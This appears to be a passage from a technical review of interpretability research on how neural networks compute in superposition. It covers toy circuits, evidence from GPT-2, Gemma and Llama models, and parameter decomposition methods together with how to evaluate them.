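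Untrained networks with random weights allowed three features at 50 neurons and eight at 400, and training with the fourth-power loss added only one or two. Before rounding down to whole features, the trained networks' advantage shrank from 42% to 18% as the layers grew. Borobia and colleagues can't tell whether it shrank because of a real limit or because the larger networks were trained too little. Much of what makes a shared code readable apparently requires no learning, as the theorem on random weights would suggest.

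Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked larger networks in less detail. With 1,000 functions and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread evenly, with a ratio of 0.06, but they didn't look for codewords there. When they compressed the original 50-neuron network's inputs into 50 dimensions, putting the inputs in superposition too, the ratio rose to 0.20, a weaker sign of sharing. Shi and colleagues therefore accept the codeword mechanism only for the tested model.

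Newgas's objection to the absolute-value experiment applies here too, because no output combines two inputs. The network also has only one layer of neurons, so errors cannot build up across layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list deeper networks and more realistic computations as open questions.

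## Evidence from language models

Language models are too large for the weight-by-weight inspection used to explain the 50-neuron network, so the evidence that they compute in superposition is indirect. Much of it is also consistent with models that don't compute in superposition.

### Whether recalling facts requires shared neurons

OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 stores many facts about both Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps. The vector for the token "Michael" can't hold them all. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors down into a few active features each, suggest that GPT-2 represents only about 30 to 100 features at a time. The model therefore has to look facts up based on context. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it has to retrieve the fact stored for Michael AND Jordan AND sport, which is basketball. If the MLP layers do this lookup, and GPT-2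 stores more facts than it has neurons, then it computes more ANDs than it has neurons.

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons. No reliable count exists of the facts it stores, but its weights have room for far more facts than it has neurons. The MLP layers contain about 57 million weights. If each weight held one bit and each fact took 20 bits, they could store 2.8 million facts, or 77 per neuron.

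The weaker premise is that every fact needs its own AND. A single neuron that fires for Michael Jordan can add his sport, team and nationality to the model's state at once. The number of ANDs needed then depends on how many names and phrases the model recognizes, not on how many facts it knows about them. The relation ("plays the sport of") doesn't have to be part of an AND either, because language models also recall facts by adding up contributions that are each insufficient alone. Suppose that in "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" adds 1 to the scores of Rome and Italy, and "country of" adds 1 to the scores of Italy, France and Spain. Italy gets the highest score, 2, although no neuron has computed Colosseum AND country.

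Names are harder to handle by addition, as the example of Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning showed. Even so, the layer may compute fewer functions than the number of facts it stores. "Plays basketball" is one function, no matter how many athletes play it, and the two-neuron network that memorizes any number of name pairs produces only one readable answer. The argument therefore makes it likely that facts share neurons, but it doesn't show that a later layer could read each AND separately, as it could in universal AND.

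In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to understand how a language model stores and recalls facts in superposition, using the narrow task of naming an athlete's sport. Five early MLP layers, taken out of a pretrained model, were enough to turn the sum of the vectors for the tokens in a name into a linear representation of the sport, with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. The team ruled out some simple explanations of how the layers do this, but considered its attempt to reverse-engineer them mostly a failure. Few studies have built on this work. Constructed layers show that shared neurons can store facts, but not that language models store them in the same way.

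### Plateaus in a model's response

The theory also predicts that if features interfere with each other, a deep network needs something like error-correction layers, so small disturbances of its internal state should have little effect on its output.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) changed the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 and measured how much its next-token probabilities moved. The residual stream is the running total to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. They changed this vector after the first layer, at the last token of a ten-token text. When they rotated a real vector in a random direction, the predictions barely changed until it had turned by about 40°. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately. Real vectors thus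 lie on a plateau, a region where moving the vector barely changes the output.

Moving a real vector toward another real one also ended the plateau sooner than moving it in a random direction. Error correction would explain both results. GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions, so a random direction typically overlaps with any one feature's direction by only about 0.036. If the model removes errors of up to 1/4 in each feature, a random disturbance must have a length of about 7 to push a typical feature over that threshold, while a disturbance along the feature's own direction needs a length of only 1/4. The difference between two real vectors is a mixture of perhaps a few hundred features, so the length needed in that direction should be in between.

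The result about directions has not held up well. Purely random directions have much less effect than random directions with a realistic covariance, so the outcome depends heavily on the baseline. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) studied better baselines in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, and Heimersheim then added a note to the original report saying that baseline effects might explain most of the difference.

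The plateaus are real, but they have a simpler explanation. A reader of the report pointed out that similar inputs usually have similar correct answers, so any accurate model has to tolerate small changes in its state, with or without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment can't distinguish the two cases, but replied that the objection doesn't explain how the model ignores the changes. He said something in the model must act like a threshold.

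Later experiments showed where this threshold comes from, but not what purpose it serves. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found no plateaus in untrained models. They appear during training, and their boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, moved the internal state of GPT-2 Large in small steps from the state for one text to the state for another that differed only in its last token. For some pairs of texts the output changed steadily, but for others it stayed almost constant, jumped, and stayed almost constant again. Each layer made the jump sharper. Holding the attention layers' outputs fixed made little difference, but holding the MLP layers' outputs fixed eliminated the plateaus.

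Under the theory, error correction would happen in the MLP layers, but a model could also draw boundaries between meanings there. Janiak and colleagues found that dissimilar prompts fall into different regions, which fits the second explanation. A classifier with a separate neuron for each category would also produce plateaus with sharp boundaries, so plateaus are weak evidence for error correction and weaker evidence for superposition.

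### Whether models favor the directions of features

If a model corrects errors in superposed features, it should respond more readily to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change split between two features, because each half of the split change may stay below its feature's threshold.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The models' true features are unknown, so they used candidate features. For gender, they averaged the difference between the model's vectors for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" over at least 30 such pairs. They then rotated the model's state at an early layer toward one candidate, another, or a mixture of the two, and recorded the angle needed to change the state near the end of the model by a set amount.

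Let a and b be the parts of a disturbance that lie along the two directions, each divided by the size at which that direction alone reaches the threshold. The mixtures that just reached the threshold fitted the formula

a^p + b^p = 1.

If p is 2, this is a circle, and an even mixture has as much effect as either pure direction. If p is larger, the even mixture must be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) to have the same effect. The last column of the table uses this factor to convert the exponents measured in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model.

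| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Extra size needed by an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting sentences | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | under 1% |
| Main axes of variation | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | under 1% |
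| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1% |

The preference for candidate features is small but consistent. For directions from contrasting sentences, it appeared in all six models and with every variation of the method that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried. When they gradually turned these directions toward random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The true preference may be stronger, because the candidates probably don't match the real features exactly. In a small denoising network with known features and 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons, the exponent was 3 to 3.4. It fell to 2.3 to 2.6 when the test directions had an overlap of only about 0.8 with the true ones.

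This is the most direct test so far, and it rules out a model that responds only to the overall size of a disturbance, but not one with dedicated neurons. Gemma-2-9B's state has 3,584 dimensions, so 33 contrasting-sentence directions fit without any superposition, and a network with a separate neuron and threshold for each would favor them too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that the model may have learned to be robust, or may push disturbed states back toward the region where real ones lie, without correcting individual features. A high exponent p is also not enough to identify a feature, because their preliminary searches for the directions with the largest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

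### Exclusive ors that nobody needs

Some of the functions that can be read from a language model seem to have no use. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) took statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He trained linear probes on the state of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B at the final period of each statement, using 80% of the statements for training and the rest for testing. The probes detected whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. This is the exclusive or (XOR) of two unrelated features, and Marks could think of no reason for the model to compute it. He had expected the experiment to fail, but the XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect in every case he tried.

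The theorem on random weights predicts something like this, because a layer that makes every pairwise AND readable also makes every pairwise XOR readable. One commenter on the result suggested a similar mechanism for trained models, in which the model computes one feature slightly differently when another is on, and a probe can use the difference.

Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices, repeated the experiment, and concluded that random processing doesn't explain the probes' success. But shuffling also destroys the features from which a layer would form the XOR. There is no reason to expect a shuffled model to carry a clear signal for "not" to the end of the sentence, whereas the theorem assumes that the two features are already present. The control therefore rules out a model that is random throughout, but not a trained model that computes XORs by accident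 from features it has learned.

Other details also suggest that the XOR is an accidental by-product. In Marks's data, the two original features lay along the first and third most important axes of variation, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth axis onward. Another researcher, using a different model and different texts, got probe accuracy above 90% for the individual features but at most 75% for their XOR, which is no better than a probe for OR would do, since OR and XOR agree on three of the four combinations.

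The result worried Marks because it implies that probes could fail on texts unlike their training data. If we train a probe to detect feature A on texts where feature B is always off, it could learn A XOR B instead, because the two are identical on those texts. When B is on, they are opposites, so a probe that had learned the XOR would be wrong every time. In practice, when Marks trained a probe for true statements on the "Alice" texts, it worked well on the "Bob" texts, though probes trained on plain statements did worse on negated ones.

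Newgas explains why such failures aren't more common. In his universal AND circuit, both A and A XOR B are readable, but the XOR needs larger weights. The largest weight on the average output of any class of neurons is 4 for a single input and 13.3 for the XOR, where it falls on the smallest class. When the weights are spread over individual neurons, the sum of their squares is about 12 times as large for the XOR as for a single input. Training that penalizes large weights will therefore usually favor the single input. He notes that penalizing absolute values instead of squares could reverse this preference for some weight patterns.

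As with random layers, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the value. Shi and colleagues call this the existence-versus-use gap. Closing it would require changing the value inside the model and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Marks's definition of a represented feature requires only that a probe can read it, so his XORs show how much a layer computes incidentally, but they don't show that language models rely on computation in superposition.

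### Circuits made of a few hundred neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that some tasks need very little of the network, although we might expect every task to involve a large part of it if neurons are shared. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, another Meta model, makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" rather than "The parents is".

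They measured the model's preference for the right verb as the difference between the scores of the two forms. To test a set of neurons, they let those neurons work normally and fixed all the others at their average outputs. The faithfulness of the set is the share of the preference that survives:

faithfulness = (preference with only the set working − preference with no neurons working) / (normal preference − preference with no neurons working).

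If the normal preference is 5, the preference with every neuron fixed is 1, and the preference with only the set working is 4.8, the faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula with the set fixed and everything else working. It should be close to 0, since otherwise neurons outside the set can do the same job.

About 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the 458,752 in the model's 32 MLP layers, gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Earlier studies had found much larger neuron circuits, partly because they used the MLP layers' outputs, which mix the contributions of all the neurons in a layer. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from these outputs. With a better method of ranking neurons, they were as small as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features.

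Single neurons can also strongly affect a model's answer. For a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method identified 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues selected 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting one particular neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

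This is hard to reconcile with a circuit like the one Newgas found, in which every neuron contributes to every output, but it doesn't conflict with sharing neurons in general. In the 50-neuron network trained on fourth-power loss, each function uses only five to seven neurons, and the construction for embedding many small networks in a large one works only if each small network occupies a small part of it. Those circuits are both sparse and shared. To distinguish sharing from dedicated neurons, researchers have to check whether the same neurons appear in many different circuits, which they can't do by studying one task at a time. If no two circuits could overlap, the model would have room for about 2,300 circuits of 200 neurons. If it has more skills than that, each needing as many neurons, it must reuse some.

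The descriptions of the neurons give some evidence of such reuse. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one of those that promote the answer "Austin" responds to words ending in "un", so neither seems to be reserved for this question.

Subject-verb agreement is also an easy case for dedicated neurons, because it matters in almost every sentence and theory predicts the most sharing for rarely needed features. The paired sentences differ only in grammatical number, so the measure leaves out whatever the model needs for the rest of the sentence. The connections are less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

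### More neurons with the same number of weights

If sharing neurons causes harmful interference, a network should improve when the same number of nonzero weights is spread over more neurons. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) test this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They split each neuron into two or more, each of which keeps only part of the original's inputs. Copying the output weights would raise the number of weights, so they remove the smallest ones until the number of nonzero weights is the same as before, and then continue training.

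An introductory example uses a network with 32 yes/no inputs, divided into eight groups of four. The network must determine whether all the inputs in at least one group are on. With eight neurons, it was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two, without adding weights, raised accuracy to 99.4% when the split kept each group's inputs together and to 88.7% when it divided them at random.

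Even random splits help because they make full interference between groups much rarer, while useful combinations become only somewhat rarer. Suppose a neuron that reads every input is split into two, and each input goes to one of them at random. Two groups of four inputs interfere fully only if all eight inputs end up in the same new neuron. The chance of this is 1/2⁸ for each new neuron, or 1/128 in total, while the chance that a single group stays together is 1/8. In a wide network, enough neurons still read each whole group. With only eight original neurons, a random split keeps each group together in about one of them on average, and some groups in none, which may be why it did worse than the informed split.

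Gains were largest when there were many groups per neuron, as expected if interference is the cause, though with eight neurons they leveled off beyond about 16 groups. Accuracy also improved most where the groups' weight patterns came to overlap less, which is consistent with the same explanation. The lower limits on computation are stated in terms of the number of weights, but these results show that the number of neurons still matters when the number of weights is fixed.

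However, the introductory network didn't need to share neurons. Eight neurons, each reading one group with a bias of −3, would solve the task exactly, but training didn't find that solution. The experiment therefore shows that splitting neurons helps training escape unnecessary sharing, but not that superposition was the best use of the original eight neurons.

Kong and colleagues also found consistent accuracy gains in image classifiers, including ones for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They left transformers to future work, so it is unknown whether language models would improve in the same way.

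## What this means for reading learned circuits

People who design networks by hand usually give each step of the computation its own neurons and connect them only to the inputs they need. Analysts often look for the same structure in trained networks. They treat a circuit as a small set of neurons and connections, delete everything else, and check whether the behavior remains. When functions share neurons, this search can fail or return a circuit that does something else.

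### When a circuit is not a small set of connections

In the dense circuit that Newgas found for universal AND, every neuron contributes to every AND, so an analyst would be misled by keeping only the neurons with the largest readout weights for one pair of inputs. These are the neurons with negative weights on both inputs, about 60 of the 1,000. If all other inputs are off, they respond only when both inputs of the pair are off. The pruned readout is therefore 0.2 when both inputs are off and 0 when both are on, whereas the full readout is 0 and 1. The two-neuron network for athletes' names would also mislead an analyst who searched for neurons that fire on famous names, because both of its neurons are inactive for every famous pair.

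The theory of deeper networks predicts small circuits instead. Linsefors and Bushnaq expect active circuits to occupy a small share of each layer, because every active neuron lets through noise from inactive circuits. Newgas's network has no earlier layer to pass on such noise. Its errors come from other active inputs, and averaging over more neurons reduces them.

Depth can't be the whole explanation, since the 50-neuron network trained on fourth-power loss has a single layer and still uses only five to seven neurons per function. The tasks also differ in how much overlap they need. An AND requires neurons that read both of its inputs. With random connections in a layer of 1,000 neurons, each input has to connect to about 100 neurons for two inputs to share ten, so a network that needs every pairwise AND has to connect each input to a sizable part of the layer. When each function depends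 on only one input, shared neurons only add interference, so short codewords work better.

Dense circuits are most likely in a single layer with clean inputs, where many combinations of the same inputs matter. Weight decay also favors them. Small circuits are more likely when earlier layers add noise, when the functions being computed are unrelated, or when the loss punishes large errors.

Language models have many layers and many unrelated skills, which is consistent with the small set of neurons Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. But the researchers had to keep about 100,000 connections, so a circuit with few neurons can still be far too large to read one connection at a time.

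### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of components, each of which may put some weight on every connection. It therefore doesn't assume that a circuit consists of particular neurons or connections. For example, suppose one neuron reads x1 + x2 and another reads x1 − x2. Both neurons depend on both inputs, but the weights split into one component that multiplies x1 and another that multiplies x2. When x2 is zero, its component can be deleted without changing either neuron's output.

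In the attribution-based method of Braun and colleagues, each component is as large as the whole network. Training adjusts the components to meet several goals at once:

1. The components must add up to the trained weights.
2. For each batch of inputs, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the outputs. It then runs the network with only the highest-ranked components, whose number the researcher fixes in advance, and the outputs must match the original ones.
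3. Each component in use should have weight matrices of low rank. A matrix of rank one, the simplest case, computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies one fixed output vector by the result.

Braun and colleagues tested this on small networks whose parts they believed they knew. One was Elhage and colleagues' storage model, with five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and each column is the expected component for one feature. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, returns at most two components here. The attribution-based method found all five. Their directions were almost exactly right (average cosine similarity 0.998), but they were about 11% too short.

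They also applied it to the original 100-ReLU network and obtained a component for each of the 100 functions. To check these components, they deleted half of them at random. The output changed only slightly if the components for the active inputs remained, and a lot if they were deleted. Some components also partly computed the function for a second input, so deleting them caused larger errors whenever that input was active.

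The method requires many parameters because each component is as large as the layer it describes. The MLP layer of this network has 100,000 weights, so the 130 components used in training contain 13 million numbers. The researcher also has to guess how many components each batch needs. If the guess is too high, training spreads one function over several components.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address both problems. Each of their components is a rank-one part of a single weight matrix, which takes 1,050 numbers for a 50 × 1,000 matrix instead of 50,000. (They call these parts subcomponents, because an analyst may later group several into one component.) A learned estimate replaces the fixed number of active components:

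1. For each component and input, a small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1. A component with g = 1 stays intact, and one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount.
3. The altered network must still produce the original output.
4. A penalty pushes every g toward zero, while the components must still add up to the trained weights.

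Random shrinking is a stricter test than deleting all the unimportant components together. Suppose two components add 5 and −5 to the same output. Deleting both changes nothing, so a test that only deletes both would count them as unimportant. Deleting just one changes the output by 5, which random shrinking reveals.

The stochastic method recovered the storage model's columns, with lengths accurate to about 3%. It also passed a test that the attribution-based method failed. In this test, the researchers inserted an identity matrix, which passes the state on unchanged, into the middle of the storage model. With room for 20 components, the stochastic method used five for the features and two for the identity matrix. Two is correct because the matrix treats the whole two-dimensional state alike and does nothing specific to any feature.

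### Ten thousand components of a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random shrinking was too weak a test at this scale because it rarely hits the most harmful combination of components. In decompositions trained with random shrinking alone, a deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal made the output worse than random guessing. The new method includes such a search in training.

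The new method also corrects for the possibility that a rank-one component contains several circuits. In Gibson's ping-pong construction, layers of width 21 can hold 64 circuits, and groups of eight share the same neurons at one end. The weights of such a group add up to a single rank-one matrix. Only one circuit is active at a time, so the importance penalty is the same whether the method keeps the group together or splits it. The new method adds a penalty proportional to s·log₂(1 + s) for a component that is important at s positions in the text. This added penalty is about 4,610 for one component needed at 512 positions, but about 4,100 in total for two components needed at 256 positions each, so splitting the group lowers it.

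The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available components. On average, 205 of these, or about 2% of those in use, were important at any one position. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed, which suggests that the method doesn't produce finer and finer parts just because more components are available.

Many of the components span several of the units that analysts normally study. An attention layer, for example, consists of several heads, each with its own pattern of attention to earlier words. In this model, a single pair of components produces attention to recent words in several heads at once. Deleting one member of the pair sharply reduced this attention, while deleting any other component of the same matrix had little effect on it. An analyst studying individual heads would naturally attribute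 attention to the previous word to one head in the second layer, because that head attends mostly to that word.

### Whether there can be more components than rows or columns

A network that computes in superposition may have more functions than its weight matrices have rows or columns, so a limit on the number of components could exclude the networks of most interest. In a forum discussion of the stochastic method, one reader understood the limit to be the larger of a matrix's two dimensions. Under that limit, the method could not explain a layer with 100 inputs, 200 neurons and 100 outputs that handles 500 concepts. Bushnaq replied that no such limit exists. He acknowledged that none of the paper's test networks shows this directly, but said he had found far more components in use in a weight matrix of a tiny language model than the matrix's larger dimension, a result he called very preliminary.

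*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* supports only part of this. It claims that the components may outnumber a matrix's smaller dimension, and its tests confirm that, with five components from a 2 × 5 matrix and 100 from a 50 × 1,000 matrix. No reported test yields more components than the larger dimension.

The 2026 paper allows a matrix to have more components than either of its dimensions, but the matrices in the language model's second layer have far fewer. The four attention matrices are 768 × 768 and have 15, 48, 226 and 97 components in use. The whole layer has 848, which leaves 462 for its two MLP matrices, so every matrix in this layer has fewer components than its smaller dimension. This is only weak evidence against Bushnaq's claim, because Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the method decomposed this layer badly.

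Any matrix can be written as a sum of as many rank-one matrices as we like, but it is harder to find components that pass the removal test. In the 100-ReLU network, 100 input directions lie in 1,000 dimensions, so each component can respond only to its own input. With more than 1,000 inputs that would be impossible. Some components would respond slightly to other inputs, and deleting them would slightly change the output even when their own inputs were off. A method that finds more components than either dimension of the matrix therefore has to allow some interference.

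Decomposing the dense AND circuit's weights does not explain how it computes the ANDs, no matter how many components are used. Its first layer has one column of weights for each of the 100 inputs, and all 4,950 ANDs use the same 100 columns. The natural decomposition has one component per input, so no component belongs to a particular AND. The ANDs arise only when the ReLUs act on sums of these columns.

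Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this gap and roughly measure how strongly components interact at neurons. In the language model's first layer, most pairs interact weakly, but a few components interact with nearly all the others. They hope networks keep unrelated circuits apart to avoid interference. But in the dense AND circuit, every component affects every neuron.

### Testing a method against the wrong answer

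Braun and colleagues designed the 100-ReLU network as a test with a known answer. They assumed that each function had its own mechanism, involving both the input and output weights of the 50 neurons, and reported that their method recovered all 100. The stochastic method of Bushnaq and colleagues also found 100 components in the input weights, but it treated the output weights as a single rank-50 block that the network uses as a whole. They concluded that the earlier method had split the output weights by mistake, because the number of active components was poorly chosen. Yet each paper reported that its own method had found the network's true mechanisms.

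Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the network's low loss came from the mixing of inputs through the residual connection. Neither decomposition had shown this. Bushnaq agreed in the forum discussion that the network was a worse test than he and his coauthors had hoped.

The 100 input components still describe the weights correctly, because each uses the same neurons as the network does for that input. But this match is weak evidence about what the network computes. The input weights of any network that reads 100 independent directions can be split by input in the same way, even if the weights are random. The match looked like confirmation of 100 separate mechanisms because the researchers already expected to find them.

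The attribution-based method finds the expected components only within a narrow range of settings, so a researcher who trusts a wrong answer will also choose the settings that reproduce it. The stochastic method's results depend on its settings too. With a stronger importance penalty, it splits the output weights into roughly one component per function, much as the older method did. Bushnaq and colleagues reject that split because it reproduces the network's output poorly. This is a better reason than disagreement with a presumed mechanism, but it still requires deciding how much error is acceptable.

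Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer their fourth-power network as a replacement and plan to test both methods on it. They worked out its mechanism from the weights and from experiments, without using parameter decomposition. For these tests they also kept a version that embeds the inputs in 1,000 dimensions, where features don't line up with coordinates. This version is harder to decompose and closer to real networks.

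The new answer is also incomplete. It doesn't fully explain why the large input weights vary, so it can't show that a decomposition is wrong about those variations. It also doesn't settle the dispute over the output weights. They are close to a single linear map, the pseudoinverse of the input weights, but they also read each function from roughly its own codeword. An analyst could reasonably count them as one component or as 100.

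### What would count as understanding a shared circuit

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from the presence of a feature in a layer to an explanation of what the network computes. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, because a network can contain a readable value without using it. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring how the network's behavior changes.

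The transplant test on the fourth-power network meets that requirement. The test moved neuron outputs from one input's codeword to another's, and the explanation correctly predicted which function the network would then output. In the embedded version, the prediction held in 99.9% of cases.

Rebuilding the network tests whether the explanation leaves out anything important. The rebuilt fourth-power network replaces 10,000 trained weights with its three numbers and a table of 5,000 yes/no entries for the codewords, and its loss is only 13% higher. The description has to be short for this test to mean much, because a complete list of the weights would reproduce the network perfectly without explaining it. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more deceptive example, in which an analyst invents a separate component for every training text and chooses its weights to give the right output. These components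 reproduce every known answer, but they don't show how the network computes those answers or what it will do with a new text.

Neither test is enough alone. A low loss in a rebuilt network doesn't show that an analyst has identified the codewords the original network uses, because networks built from designed codewords do as well as the one rebuilt from the trained codewords. Successful transplants do show this, because they take place inside the original network. But a transplant could succeed even if the analyst had missed much of what else the network does. Those omissions would raise the loss of a rebuilt network.

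By these standards, the decomposed language model is only partly understood. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components marked as important at each position, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the selected components miss much of what it learned later. The researchers also draw graphs of how strongly components influence one another, but note that nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph.

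They did correctly predict the effect of one edit to a component. The component was active where the model was about to complete an emoticon, and they changed its output so that the model would write "o" next. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, and they had picked a behavior that seemed to depend on very few components.

### Whether an analyst can ignore interference

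It may be too strict to require an explanation to account for every small interaction. In theoretical models of superposed circuits, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels. If 10,000 inactive circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 at random, the total is typically about 0.1 in magnitude. If an adversary then deletes every circuit with a negative contribution, about 5,000 positive ones remain and the total rises to about 5. The removal test would count the inactive circuits as important, although the network hardly uses them.

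Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to survive every possible deletion. Someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology will delete one set of components and use the edited model on many texts. That set is very unlikely to match the random noise on any particular text, and if it did, the model would do worse only on that text. So when they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary that chooses the deletions must use the same ones for a whole batch of texts. This makes the description slightly unfaithful, because the inactive circuits do have some influence, but they think a much shorter description is worth it.

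Bushnaq and colleagues' results show that some of the remaining errors are harmful. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful deletions and 40 after 320 steps, even though each deletion applied to all 128 texts in the batch. Some sets of supposedly unimportant components therefore matter a great deal on many texts at once. They think better methods could make decompositions substantially more robust.

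A deeper objection is that a network may use its interference. An analyst could easily have dismissed the small overlaps between input directions in the original 100-ReLU network as noise, yet the network's apparent advantage depended on them. The fourth-power network doesn't use its interference, but it shrinks its outputs to limit the leaks between functions. An analyst who left out those leaks couldn't explain why the outputs are so small.

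Bhagat and colleagues' experiment suggests that, at least in small networks, researchers can test whether interference is only noise by removing it and training again. If it was only noise, the network should do at least as well without it. The original 100-ReLU network lost its advantage when the interference was removed.
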